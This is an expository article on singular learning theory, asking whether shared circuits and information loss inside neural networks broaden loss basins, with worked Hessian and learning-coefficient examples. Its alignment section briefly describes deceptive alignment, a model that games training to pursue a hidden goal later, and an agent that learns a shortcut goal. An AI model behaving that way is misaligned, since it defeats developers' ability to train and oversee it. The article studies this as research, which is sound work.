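# Reuse of circuits across inputs and the broadness of loss basins

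## What is being claimed about reuse and broad basins?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which consist of its weights and biases. Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that most reduces the loss, a score of how badly the network does on training examples. Large networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their examples, so an enormous number of settings reach the same low loss. These settings don't all work the same way inside or do the same thing on new inputs, so it matters which one training finds.

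Some researchers look for the answer in the geometry of *parameter space*, which has one dimension for each weight and bias, so that every setting of the network is a point in it. A *loss basin* is a region around a minimum of the loss where the loss stays low, and it is broad if it takes up much of the space. If training tends to end up in broad basins because they take up more of the space, then anything that broadens a basin makes its solution more likely. Two things that might broaden a basin are reusing the same circuit on many inputs and discarding information partway through the computation.

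School arithmetic illustrates both. One way to add any two numbers from 0 to 99 is to look up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries. Another is the routine children learn, which needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and applies the same steps to the units and then to the tens. In a computer memory of 80,000 bits, the table takes up all the space, at 8 bits an entry. If the routine takes up 1,000 bits, the other 79,000 can have any values without affecting the sums, so $2^{79{,}000}$ settings of the memory contain the routine, while only one contains the table. Setting the bits at random would almost never produce either, but it would produce the routine far more often. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, counts unused bits in the same way to explain why random programs favor short descriptions, and then draws a parallel to neural networks with volumes in place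 of counts.

The claim about reuse is that something similar holds for a network's weights. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, and a *shared subroutine* is a circuit that the network uses on many inputs or tasks, instead of having a separate copy for each. Sharing also requires *routing weights*, which feed inputs to the subroutine and deliver its result where it is needed. If routing constrains fewer parameters than the extra copies would, a network that shares has fewer constrained parameters overall. The rest can vary, so the solution takes up more of parameter space.

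Once the addition routine has written down 2 and carried 1 in the units column, it keeps no record of whether the digits were 7 and 5 or 8 and 4. Similarly, *information loss* occurs in a network when different inputs produce identical activations (the values passing through the network) at some intermediate layer, so later layers process them identically. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, argued that this tends to flatten the basin.

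### Why the question comes up in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, which is harder when two networks behave identically throughout training for different reasons. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) worries about a model that only looks aligned because it is gaming its training to pursue some other goal later. During training, it behaves the same as a model that really wants what the developers want. According to Hubinger, which of the two models emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to arrive at some well-fitting solutions more often than others.

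*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Learning to reach the coin and learning to move right would have earned the same training score. When the coin was moved, it became clear that the agent had learned to move right.

If training is more likely to find broad basins, then knowing what makes a basin broad would help predict which algorithms and goals training produces. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described roughly this hope in a comment on Hebbar's post, using deceptive and non-deceptive policies as the example. Shah was lukewarm about the premise, writing that some people think gradient descent is more likely to find flatter basins because they are in some sense bigger, and that there may be some evidence for this, but it "hasn't seemed conclusive to me". Four years later, Levine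 still lists as a central open question whether the geometry that governs an idealized learner also predicts what gradient descent selects.

A broad basin also does not imply a good solution. Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the favored solution implements the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that happens to match it on the training data. A shortcut such as "move right" could well have the broader basin.

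### Gradients and curvature

Suppose a network with parameters $\theta$ produces a single number $f(x,\theta)$ on input $x$. The *behavioral gradient* on $x$, which is Hebbar's term, is the gradient of that output with respect to all the parameters:

$$g_x = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta).$$

The behavioral gradient for an input $x$ has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the output on $x$ changes with that parameter. Because it is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, it is generally nonzero even at a perfect fit, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

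The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the basin along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank counts the directions that curve at all. For squared error the Hessian and the behavioral gradients have a simple relation. With $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$ the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

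and differentiating twice gives

$$H=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\,g_i g_i^{\top}+\bigl(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta^2 f(x_i,\theta)\Bigr].$$

The second term in the bracket has the network's error on example $i$ as a factor. Where the network fits every example exactly, all those errors are zero and what remains is

$$H=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

So the Hessian is a sum over inputs of each behavioral gradient times its own transpose. For any direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^{\top}Hv=\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (g_i\cdot v)^2$, which is zero only when $v$ is perpendicular to every behavioral gradient. The rank of the Hessian is therefore the number of linearly independent behavioral gradients. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive the same relation for networks with several outputs,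 where each output on each input contributes a gradient of its own. (Their formula omits the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the rank.)

In a comment, Shah makes the argument by counting constraints. With $N$ parameters and $k < N$ examples, each example imposes at most one constraint, so at least $N-k$ directions have no curvature, and more do if some of the gradients are linearly dependent. A *free direction* is one along which the parameters can change without changing the loss, and *degeneracy* is the presence of free directions.

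The smallest network that shows this has two weights in a row, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$. Let it learn to multiply by 6 from the examples $x=1$ and $x=2$, and suppose training ends at $w_1=2$, $w_2=3$. The behavioral gradients are $(w_2x,\,w_1x)$, that is $(3,2)$ and $(6,4)$. They are parallel, so the second example adds no constraint that the first had not already imposed. The Hessian comes out as

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}45&30\\30&20\end{pmatrix},$$

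with eigenvalues 65 and 0. There are two parameters and two examples, but only one curved direction, because all the data can fix is the product $w_1w_2$. One weight can grow while the other shrinks, along the curve $w_1w_2=6$.

The restriction to zero loss matters because the second term is always zero at a perfect fit but can be nonzero at a local minimum where the network still makes errors. Hebbar's post originally stated the rank equality for any local minimum. The commenter Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that the step from outputs to loss needed spelling out, and after the two wrote out the chain rule, Hebbar agreed that the second term can be nonzero. With losses other than squared error, the rank can also fall below the number of independent gradients, because the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs weights each term in the sum and can be zero in some direction. This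 happens for a classifier that turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, since adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

The Hessian describes a basin only to second order, and what the reuse argument needs is volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, and for smooth enough losses (analytic ones, to be exact) it does so according to the rule

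$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\bigl(\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameters can produce the same function. A lower $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the basin is broader. The integer $m$, the multiplicity, supplies a logarithmic correction and is usually 1 in simple cases. Strictly, a coefficient measured around a particular solution is the *local* learning coefficient, which lets us compare basins.

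For an ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with radius of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so its volume scales as $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda=d/2$. Doubling $\lambda$ gives the number of parameters, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues call twice the learning coefficient the *effective parameter count*. Their full definition applies this to a loss that compares the network's outputs with its original outputs. In episode 31 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives an example of the next simplest case. If there are ten parameters but the loss is a sum of only eight squares, two parameters are free, the minimum is a two-dimensional plane, and $\lambda$ is 4 instead of the 5 that a sum of ten squares would give.

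Larger networks can have the same kind of redundancy as the two-weight network above. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes a network in which one matrix reduces a $d$-dimensional input to $r$ dimensions and a second expands it back to $d$. The two matrices hold $2dr$ numbers, but the effective parameter count is $r(2d-r)$, because any invertible change of coordinates in the middle layer doesn't change the output. With $d=100$ and $r=10$, the network has 2,000 parameters and an effective count of 1,900.

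In all of these examples half the Hessian's rank equals the learning coefficient. It does so whenever the loss is locally a sum of squares in suitable coordinates, with the remaining parameters having no effect. To see it fail, compare a few losses on the square where $w_1$ and $w_2$ both run from −1 to 1:

| Loss | Hessian rank at the origin | $\lambda$ | Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
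|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 2 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| $w_1^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |

For $w_1^2$, the low-loss region is a strip of half-width $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ along the $w_2$ axis. Only one direction curves, and half the number of curved directions gives the correct exponent, 1/2. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero along both axes, and every second derivative vanishes where they cross. A diagonal step from that point still raises the loss at fourth order, and the area of the low-loss region is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)$. The exponent $\lambda$ is therefore still 1/2, whereas counting curved directions from the Hessian at the crossing would give 0. Levine uses this example to introduce multiplicity, which is $m=2$ here and adds the logarithm that makes the region noticeably larger.

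In general, $\lambda$ is at least half the rank of the Hessian and at most half the parameter count. A zero eigenvalue can indicate either a direction in which the loss stays constant or one in which it rises slowly. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that, for polynomial neural networks at a certain kind of singular point, $\lambda$ is exactly half the number left after subtracting the dimensions of the architecture's symmetries from the parameter count, although one would have guessed a lower value.

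Exponents also leave out the constant $c$, and with it the steepness of the curved directions. A commenter on Hebbar's post warned that this could greatly affect actual volumes, and simple arithmetic supports the warning. Along a direction with curvature 1, the loss stays below 0.0001 within about 0.014 of the minimum. With curvature 0.000001, that distance is about 14, probably further than any weight would move in training. The Hessian's rank counts the two directions equally. Bushnaq and colleagues address this by measuring the exponent at a chosen level of loss instead of taking $\epsilon$ all the way to zero, so the effective parameter count excludes directions too shallow to matter at that level. They say that how to choose the level is an open problem.

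### Why a Bayesian learner cares about volume

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the parameters. It starts from a prior, a spread of probability over all of parameter space, and reweights every point by how well that point predicts the data. After $n$ examples the weight on $\theta$ is proportional to the prior times $e^{-nL(\theta)}$, where $L$ is now the average negative log-probability of the data. Points whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ get almost no weight. The total weight of a basin is thus roughly its volume at $\epsilon=1/n$, which is $n^{-\lambda}$, multiplied by $e^{-nL}$ for the loss at its bottom. Taking minus the logarithm gives the basin's cost, or free energy:

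$$nL+\lambda\log n.$$

Two solutions of equal loss differ in free energy by $(\lambda_a-\lambda_b)\log n$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this difference to compare competing basins. With Murfet's coefficients of 4 and 5, and leaving constants aside, the broader solution gets 10,000 times the weight of the narrower one at 10,000 examples. The narrower one can still outweigh it if its average loss is lower by more than about 0.0009, or about 0.000014 at a million examples. Volume therefore decides between solutions that fit about equally well, and has less influence over the rest as data accumulate.

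Gradient descent, by contrast, follows a single path downhill from one starting point, and where it ends depends on which starting points lead to which low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reserve the word "basin" for the set of starting points that lead to a region, and call the low-loss region itself a neighborhood. The volume of a basin need not be proportional to the volume of its neighborhood. In practice, gradient descent uses small random batches of data, which add noise, and a common approximation treats the result as random sampling. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) argues that this approximation is unfaithful at realistic step sizes, because the parameters keep drifting along nearly flat directions and never settle into a stable distribution. Murfet, whose research program relies on the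 analogy between the two kinds of learning, says in the AXRP interview that moving from one to the other is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether gradient descent still tends to end in low-loss regions with larger volume.

### Implementations and functions

The addition example was ambiguous about whether the table and the carrying routine are the same function. A complete table of all 10,000 sums gives the same answer as the routine to every question, so the two are implementations of one function. Now suppose the training data contain only 3,000 of the sums. A table of just those 3,000 and the routine both fit the data perfectly, but they are different functions because the table returns blanks or nonsense on the other 7,000 sums.

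Arguments about reuse can easily confuse comparisons between implementations of the same function with comparisons between different functions. If sharing makes one implementation of a function broader than another, that should interest anyone trying to read the algorithm off the weights, but users would see no difference in behavior. The alignment question is mostly about which function is learned, since the agent that reaches the coin and the agent that moves right behave differently on new inputs. Applying the claim about implementations to that question requires the further premise that the functions that generalize as intended also allow more sharing. This seems right for addition but is much less clear for goals.

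The ambiguity also affects measurement, because the volume around a network depends on what has to stay the same within it. If only the training loss has to stay low, the region around a perfect adder includes settings that get the 3,000 training sums right and the others wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues define a behavioral loss, the average squared difference between a network's outputs and its original outputs on the training inputs. Keeping this loss low rules out changes that worsen one output and improve another without changing the average training loss. But for a network that already fits its data perfectly under squared error, the behavioral loss is the same as the training loss, so the region still includes settings that get the other sums wrong. Scherlis and Belrose similarly distinguish neighborhoods of low loss from neighborhoods of similar output. Bushnaq sets the strictest requirement,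 agreement on every input the learner might ever meet, so the region contains only implementations of a single function. Each stricter requirement shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged, so $\lambda$ can only rise or stay the same.

Even then, a function may have many implementations in separate regions of parameter space, and the volume around one network covers only one of those regions. In a reply under the post, Hebbar listed the main things the post neglected and marked the number of separate regions as the most important. In principle, a very large number of narrow implementations that reuse no circuits across inputs could have more total volume than one broad implementation that does.

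## Why would one shared circuit constrain fewer parameters than many separate ones?

A working circuit constrains some of a network's parameters, because changing them would spoil its output. Replacing separate circuits with a shared one frees some of these parameters but constrains the routing weights that sharing requires, so reuse lowers the total only if it frees more parameters than it constrains.

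### Counting constrained parameters

Suppose a network performs $T$ tasks that all need the same computation, and a circuit for that computation constrains $p$ parameters. Separate copies constrain $Tp$ parameters. A shared circuit constrains $p$ parameters once, plus $r$ routing weights for each task, which makes $p+Tr$. Sharing constrains fewer when

$$p+Tr<Tp,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad T>\frac{p}{p-r},$$

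provided that $r$ is smaller than $p$. If connecting a task to the shared circuit takes as many constrained weights as building another copy, sharing never pays.

Take a circuit of 1,000 parameters. If routing takes 100 weights per task, the break-even point is 1.1 tasks, so sharing already pays with two tasks (1,200 constrained parameters against 2,000). With ten tasks it is 2,000 against 10,000. If routing takes 900 weights per task, the two designs tie at ten tasks, and sharing pays only from the eleventh on. Each further task costs $r$ instead of $p$, so with many tasks the ratio between the designs approaches $p/r$. The argument is therefore strongest for large circuits with narrow connections to the rest of the network, and gives little reason to share a circuit of a few weights. (Separate copies may need some routing as well. In that case only the extra routing that sharing requires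 counts against it.)

When the loss is locally a sum of squares, sharing lowers the learning coefficient by half the difference in the number of constrained parameters, or $\tfrac12\bigl[(T-1)p-Tr\bigr]$. For ten tasks with $p=1{,}000$ and $r=100$, the reduction is 4,000.

Several people have made the argument in words. The closest to an explicit statement comes from the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, who writes that the fewer parameters a policy needs, "the more parameters are free to vary", so the policy takes up more volume and training is likelier to find it. The post goes on to say that training should favor a few general pieces over many specialized ones. It also quotes a passage from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and others, which reaches a similar conclusion from a general bias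 toward compressed policies and doesn't mention volume. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, discuss the first author's claim that simple functions occupy exponentially more of parameter space than complicated ones. Kaarel replies that many networks weighted by volume probably generalize badly, so an explanation along these lines has to say which ones don't. None of these writers counts parameters for $T$ tasks, so the formula $p+Tr$ is a reconstruction of what their arguments seem to need. (A different argument for shared circuits starts from how often training updates reinforce them, and doesn't need volume at all.)

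The other half of the comparison, $Tp$, assumes that the constraints of separate circuits add up. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that if two parts of a network share no variables, moving along a free direction in one part cannot affect whether a direction in the other is free, so the free directions add and so do the constraints. They hold the weights between the two parts at zero in this calculation, and do not say how many more free directions there might be if those weights could vary.

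### Ten tasks and one price list

Both counts can be calculated exactly in a linear network, which only multiplies its input by matrices. Suppose a shop's software has ten tasks, such as printing the receipt and updating the accounts, and each needs the total price of the same basket. The input $x$ lists the quantities of 100 goods. The network computes $AWx$ and outputs ten numbers, one for each task.

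The matrix $W$ has ten rows of 100 weights. Each row is a slot that can hold a price list, and multiplying it by $x$ gives a total. The matrix $A$ is 10 by 10, and the routing weights in row $t$ determine how much of each slot's total goes to task $t$. The two matrices have 1,100 parameters altogether. The network is right about every basket when $AW$ has the correct price list in all ten rows.

In the first design, every slot holds the correct price list and each task reads only its own slot, so $A$ is the identity matrix. In the second, slot 1 holds the price list and all ten tasks read it. The other nine slots hold unrelated content that no task reads, so $A$ has ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. Both designs compute the same function.

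At a perfect fit, and with enough varied baskets in the data, the rank of the Hessian is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter $AW$. To first order, changing $A$ by $\delta A$ and $W$ by $\delta W$ alters the product by

$$(\delta A)\,W+A\,(\delta W).$$

Every row of the first term is a combination of the rows of $W$. There are $T$ rows, each with $\operatorname{rank}(W)$ dimensions to vary in, so this term has $T\cdot\operatorname{rank}(W)$ dimensions. Every column of the second term is a combination of the columns of $A$. With $d$ inputs there are $d$ columns, which gives $d\cdot\operatorname{rank}(A)$ dimensions. Some changes can come from either term, and these make up $\operatorname{rank}(A)\cdot\operatorname{rank}(W)$ dimensions, which the sum has counted twice. Hence

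$$\operatorname{rank}(H)=T\cdot\operatorname{rank}(W)+d\cdot\operatorname{rank}(A)-\operatorname{rank}(A)\cdot\operatorname{rank}(W).$$

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, prove a version of this for linear networks of any depth and weight matrices of any rank. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derive the same expression directly for the Hessian, but assume that every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. The more general version is the one needed here, because each design has one matrix of rank 1:

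| Design | rank(A) | rank(W) | Constrained parameters | Free directions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| One shared list, nine unread slots | 1 | 10 | 190 | 910 | 95 |

The naive count is correct for the ten copies. With ten lists of 100 prices, the formula gives $10+1{,}000-10=1{,}000$ constrained parameters. The uncertainty about weights between separate circuits doesn't affect this count, because the 90 off-diagonal entries of $A$ add 90 parameters and 90 free directions, which cancel. No solution could constrain more than 1,000 parameters, since $AW$ has only 1,000 entries, so by this measure no solution has a narrower basin than the ten copies.

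For the shared list with $p=100$ and $r=10$, the naive count of constraints is 200, but the exact count is 190 because the network can change its parameters in ten ways that leave the totals unchanged. One way is to double the prices in slot 1 and halve every task's routing weight for that slot. The other nine each add the contents of one unread slot to slot 1 and have every task subtract them again. Of the 190 remaining constraints, 100 fix the price list and 90 keep the nine unread slots out of the ten tasks' answers.

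Both learning coefficients are exact because, in these two designs, moving along the Hessian's flat directions does not change the loss. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the volume around the ten copies scales as $0.01^{500}$, or $10^{-1{,}000}$, and the volume around the shared list scales as $0.01^{95}$, or $10^{-190}$. Ignoring constants, the shared solution has about $10^{810}$ times the volume. The constants do not favor the shared list, because the loss curves more steeply along a weight that serves ten tasks than along a weight that serves one, but they would have to be enormous to offset this difference.

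A large number of separate narrow regions can't outweigh the broad one here either. Trager and colleagues prove that the solutions form a single connected set when the target matrix has a lower rank than the network could produce. To get from ten copies to one, tasks 2 to 10 take a growing share of their totals from slot 1 while the prices in their own slots shrink in proportion, so every total stays correct. Once the nine slots are empty, the tasks can stop reading them, and the slots can then hold any values. The two designs are therefore parts of one valley, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks, the broadest part accounts for nearly all of the low-loss volume.

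### Free directions and removable weights

In a 2022 comment on johnswentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov objected that if a compact solution leaves most parameters free, it should be possible to remove many of them. Vendrov asked why a model such as GPT-3 could not then be shrunk by a factor of 10 to 100, and said that in practice performance dropped dramatically after a reduction of about twofold. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a basin with half its directions completely flat would already be very broad, and that free directions need not line up with individual parameters.

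The price-list network has an example of each kind. In the shared design, most of the freedom comes from weights that can change individually. Deleting the nine unread slots and the routing weights for those slots leaves 110 of the 1,100 weights and the same function. The ten copies have 100 free directions, but changing any one of the 1,100 weights by itself alters some task's answer, so other weights must change to compensate if the loss is to stay at zero. A model that is hard to compress is therefore unlikely to contain large blocks of unused weights, but it may still have many free directions.

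### Checking the count against a theorem

Statisticians call a network of this shape *reduced-rank regression*, which means linear regression where a narrow middle layer limits the rank of the fitted matrix. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe worked out its learning coefficient in 2005, and as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes, their result covers every combination of inputs, hidden units, outputs and true rank. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, set the formula out case by case. With $d$ inputs, $h$ slots, $T$ outputs and a target matrix of rank $k$, the case that applies when $d+k>T+h$ is

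$$\lambda=\tfrac12\,(hT-hk+dk).$$

For the price lists, $d=100$, $h=T=10$ and $k=1$. The condition holds because 101 exceeds 20, and the formula gives $\tfrac12(100-10+100)=95$, which matches the count for the shared design.

Unlike the count, the theorem also gives the coefficient of the whole set of solutions, which is the lowest coefficient found anywhere in the set. No setting of these 1,100 weights that computes the function has a coefficient below 95. The two designs therefore have the highest and lowest coefficients possible for this function in this network.

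Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for the coefficient of linear networks of any depth, and for two layers it again gives 95. Aoyagi also allows for biases, which here add 5 to the coefficient, 0.5 for each of the ten outputs, whichever design the network uses. Liu and Suzuki estimated the coefficient from samples for a network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a target of rank 3. Their estimate was 6.329, while the theorem gives 6.

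A theorem is useful here because the Hessian alone can mislead. Suppose the nine spare slots are both empty and unread. The coefficient at this point is still 95, the lowest value the theorem allows. But $A$ and $W$ both have rank 1, so the Hessian's rank drops to $10+100-1=109$, which would suggest a coefficient of 54.5 and a far broader basin. Filling a spare slot or having a task read it does no harm alone, but doing both spoils the answer. The loss then rises only at fourth order, as with $w_1^2w_2^2$, so the increase does not appear in the second derivatives.

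### Different tasks and smaller circuits

The reduction depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose they need ten price lists, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, perhaps because each task uses the prices of a different country. The product $AW$ must then have rank 10, so both matrices must too. The Hessian's rank is $100+1{,}000-100=1{,}000$ for every solution, and the theorem gives a coefficient of 500, so all solutions are equally broad.

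Between these extremes, the broadest solutions constrain $100+90k$ parameters if the tasks need $k$ independent lists, or 280 for two lists, 550 for five and 1,000 for ten. Ten tasks might each need a different price list and still constrain only 280 parameters, as long as all ten lists are blends of the same two, because a linear network can share two slots among the tasks and do the blending with the routing weights. The coefficient therefore depends on the rank of the function, and a model with a fixed number of weights has no fixed complexity. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that this is awkward for anyone using the coefficient to choose a rank, because its value depends on the rank they are trying to determine.

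The size of the circuit matters as well. With $d$ goods, ten copies of one list constrain $10d$ parameters, and for $d$ of at least 10 the shared design constrains $90+d$:

| Goods on the price list | Ten copies | One shared list, nine unread slots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 110 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,090 |

At $d=10$ the two counts are equal. A price list is then only as long as a task's row of routing weights, so connecting a task to the shared list takes as many constraints as giving it its own list. In the counting argument, this is the condition $r=p$, where sharing no longer reduces the number of constraints.

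The tie is only between these two designs, which both have a coefficient of 50. For the network as a whole, a different case of the theorem's formula gives 40. One way to reach 40 is to keep a single price list and leave the nine other slots empty and unread. Another is to fill five of the spare slots with content that no task reads and have the tasks read the other four, which are empty. Emptying the spare slots didn't change the coefficient at 100 goods, but it does with short lists. A tie between one filled-up shared design and ten copies therefore doesn't show that reuse has stopped helping.

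Most real networks put nonlinear units between their matrices, which makes an exact count much harder. Singh and colleagues tested how well their formulas for linear networks apply to small networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and with tanh units, which squash values smoothly into a fixed range. Many eigenvalues that would be exactly zero in a linear network were tiny but not zero. For one ReLU network, they kept only as many of the Hessian's leading eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts, and these reproduced the full matrix with an error of 0.002%. That is encouraging for the counting method, but the formula assumes weight matrices of full rank. Neither price-list design satisfies that assumption, so the experiments do not compare shared circuits with copies.

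### Why the argument needs many data points

The counts above hold only if the training data contain enough varied baskets for every wrong price to affect the loss. With too few baskets, some errors don't affect the loss, and the parameters behind them are free in either design. Singh and colleagues prove that, for linear networks at a perfect fit, the Hessian's rank cannot exceed the number of outputs times the number of independent directions among the inputs. Five baskets and ten outputs can therefore impose at most 50 constraints, however many circuits the network contains.

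For the price lists, the formula needs only a small change. The number of independent baskets, $n$, replaces $d$, and the rank of $W$'s outputs on those baskets replaces the rank of $W$. Ten copies then constrain $10n$ parameters, up to a maximum of 1,000. The shared design also constrains $10n$ up to ten baskets, and $90+n$ from there up to 100:

| Independent baskets in the data | Ten copies | One shared list |
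|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 110 |
| 50 | 500 | 140 |
| 100 or more | 1,000 | 190 |

With ten or fewer baskets, the shared design has no advantage. The full advantage appears only when there are as many independent baskets as prices on the list. Between those two points, the data limit the rank of both designs, but they limit the rank of the ten copies more.

In the table, every basket comes with the right answer for all ten tasks. If each basket instead belongs to only one task, and the baskets are varied and divided evenly among the tasks, it takes more baskets for the two designs to differ. Each example then adds one constraint to either design until the total reaches 190. After that, more examples add no constraints to the shared design, but they keep constraining the separate copies until the total reaches 1,000. As a rule of thumb, sharing makes this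 kind of difference only when the training set has more than $p+Tr$ labeled answers, and it takes about $Tp$ to see the full difference. If a network's circuits have millions of parameters, its training set may not have that many labeled answers.

The design also affects how the network prices new baskets. Suppose the data contain 50 independent baskets, each with answers for all ten tasks. If each task has its own copy of the price list, each copy can vary separately in the 50 directions that the data don't constrain. Much of the low-loss region around this solution therefore consists of networks whose tasks use different prices for the same new basket. If the tasks share one list, they all use the same price for a new basket, although that price may be wrong.

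## Does discarding information inside a network flatten its basin?

The price-list example involved counting the parameters that circuits constrain. Hebbar started instead with the training inputs, each of which can place one constraint on the parameters. Hebbar argued that many of these constraints become redundant when a network discards the differences between inputs partway through.

### From merged inputs to dependent gradients

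Shah's count, in which $k$ training inputs normally leave at least $N-k$ of the $N$ dimensions free, has a geometric version. The parameter settings that give the right output on one input form a surface, and the settings that fit all the data lie where these surfaces intersect. Each new surface normally removes one dimension, just as two planes in ordinary space cross in a line.

Sometimes an input removes nothing. If the second plane coincides with the first, every setting that fits one input also fits the other, and the whole plane remains. The behavioral gradients reveal this, because the gradient for an input is perpendicular to that input's surface. A gradient that is a combination of the others adds no constraint, at least to first order. If $G$ is the matrix with the behavioral gradients as its columns, Hebbar's key result is

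$$\dim(\text{solution set})\le N-\operatorname{rank}(G).$$

A solution set can therefore have more than $N-k$ dimensions only if the gradients are dependent. Hebbar expected training to favor such sets, other things being equal, but experiments on very small networks gave little support for this.

The cause of the dependence, in Hebbar's account, is usually information loss. Once several inputs *merge*, so that their activations at some layer are identical, a small change to any later weight changes all their outputs by the same amount. Their gradients agree in every entry for a later parameter and can differ only in the entries for earlier ones. The gradient for merged input $i$ is

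$$g_i=(u_i,\,v),$$

where $u_i$ holds the early entries and $v$, the same for every merged input, holds the later ones.

A network with three parameters shows the effect. Let $f(x)=b+c\,w\,x$, with $w=0$ and $c=1$. The middle activation $wx$ is zero for every input, so all inputs merge. The gradient with respect to $(w,b,c)$ is $(x,1,0)$, which gives $(1,1,0)$ for $x=1$ and $(2,1,0)$ for $x=2$. These differ only in the entry for $w$, the one parameter before the merge. The gradient for $x=3$ is $(3,1,0)$, which is twice the second gradient minus the first, so a third input adds no constraint, and the same is true of any further input.

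### How many constraints can merged inputs impose?

Suppose 50 inputs merge at a layer with 20 parameters before it. Each early part $u_i$ has 20 entries, so at most 20 of them are independent, and the common part $v$ can add one more dimension. At most 21 of the 50 gradients are therefore independent, and the other 29 or more add no constraint.

Here, the gradients of the merged inputs are guaranteed to be dependent only if there are at least 22 of those inputs. Hebbar wrote that dependence is guaranteed once the merged inputs outnumber the parameters before the merge, which would put the threshold at 21. The three-parameter network is a counterexample, because it has one parameter before the merge and two merged inputs with independent gradients.

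The earlier the merge, the fewer parameters come before it and the stronger the limit:

| Parameters before the merge | Most independent gradients from 50 merged inputs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 21 |
| 40 | 41 |
| 49 or more | 50 |

ReLU units can strengthen the effect. A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative. Its output is then zero, and small changes to the weights that feed it have no effect, so the gradient entries for those weights are zero. If every unit in a layer is off for all 50 inputs, the early parts $u_i$ vanish and the 50 gradients are identical. The inputs then impose a single constraint, no matter how many parameters come before the merge.

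ReLU merges are also more stable. In the three-parameter network, the inputs merge only when $w$ is exactly zero. Inputs that merge because ReLU units are off stay merged when the weights change slightly, so these merges occupy whole regions of parameter space.

In most tasks the inputs would merge in several groups, since a network that merged all of them could give only one answer. Each group has its own later part $v$, so the limit becomes the number of early parameters plus the number of groups. The 100 possible pairs of digits have only 19 different sums, from 0 to 18. If a network uses 20 parameters to reduce each pair to its sum, the 100 pairs have at most 39 independent gradients. (If the network has several outputs, the number of groups counts once for each output. If it has connections that skip layers, the inputs must also agree in whatever those connections carry past the merge.)

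### Do fewer independent gradients mean more volume?

Hebbar's inequality only sets an upper limit on the dimension of the solution set, so dependent gradients allow a larger set but do not guarantee one. The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn made this point in the comments on Hebbar's post and again in a critical post in September 2022. If the gradients are independent, the submersion theorem, a standard result, guarantees a smooth solution set of $N-k$ dimensions. The theorem does not apply to dependent gradients, and Becker-Kahn warned that there is no simple rule by which the set gets bigger in that case.

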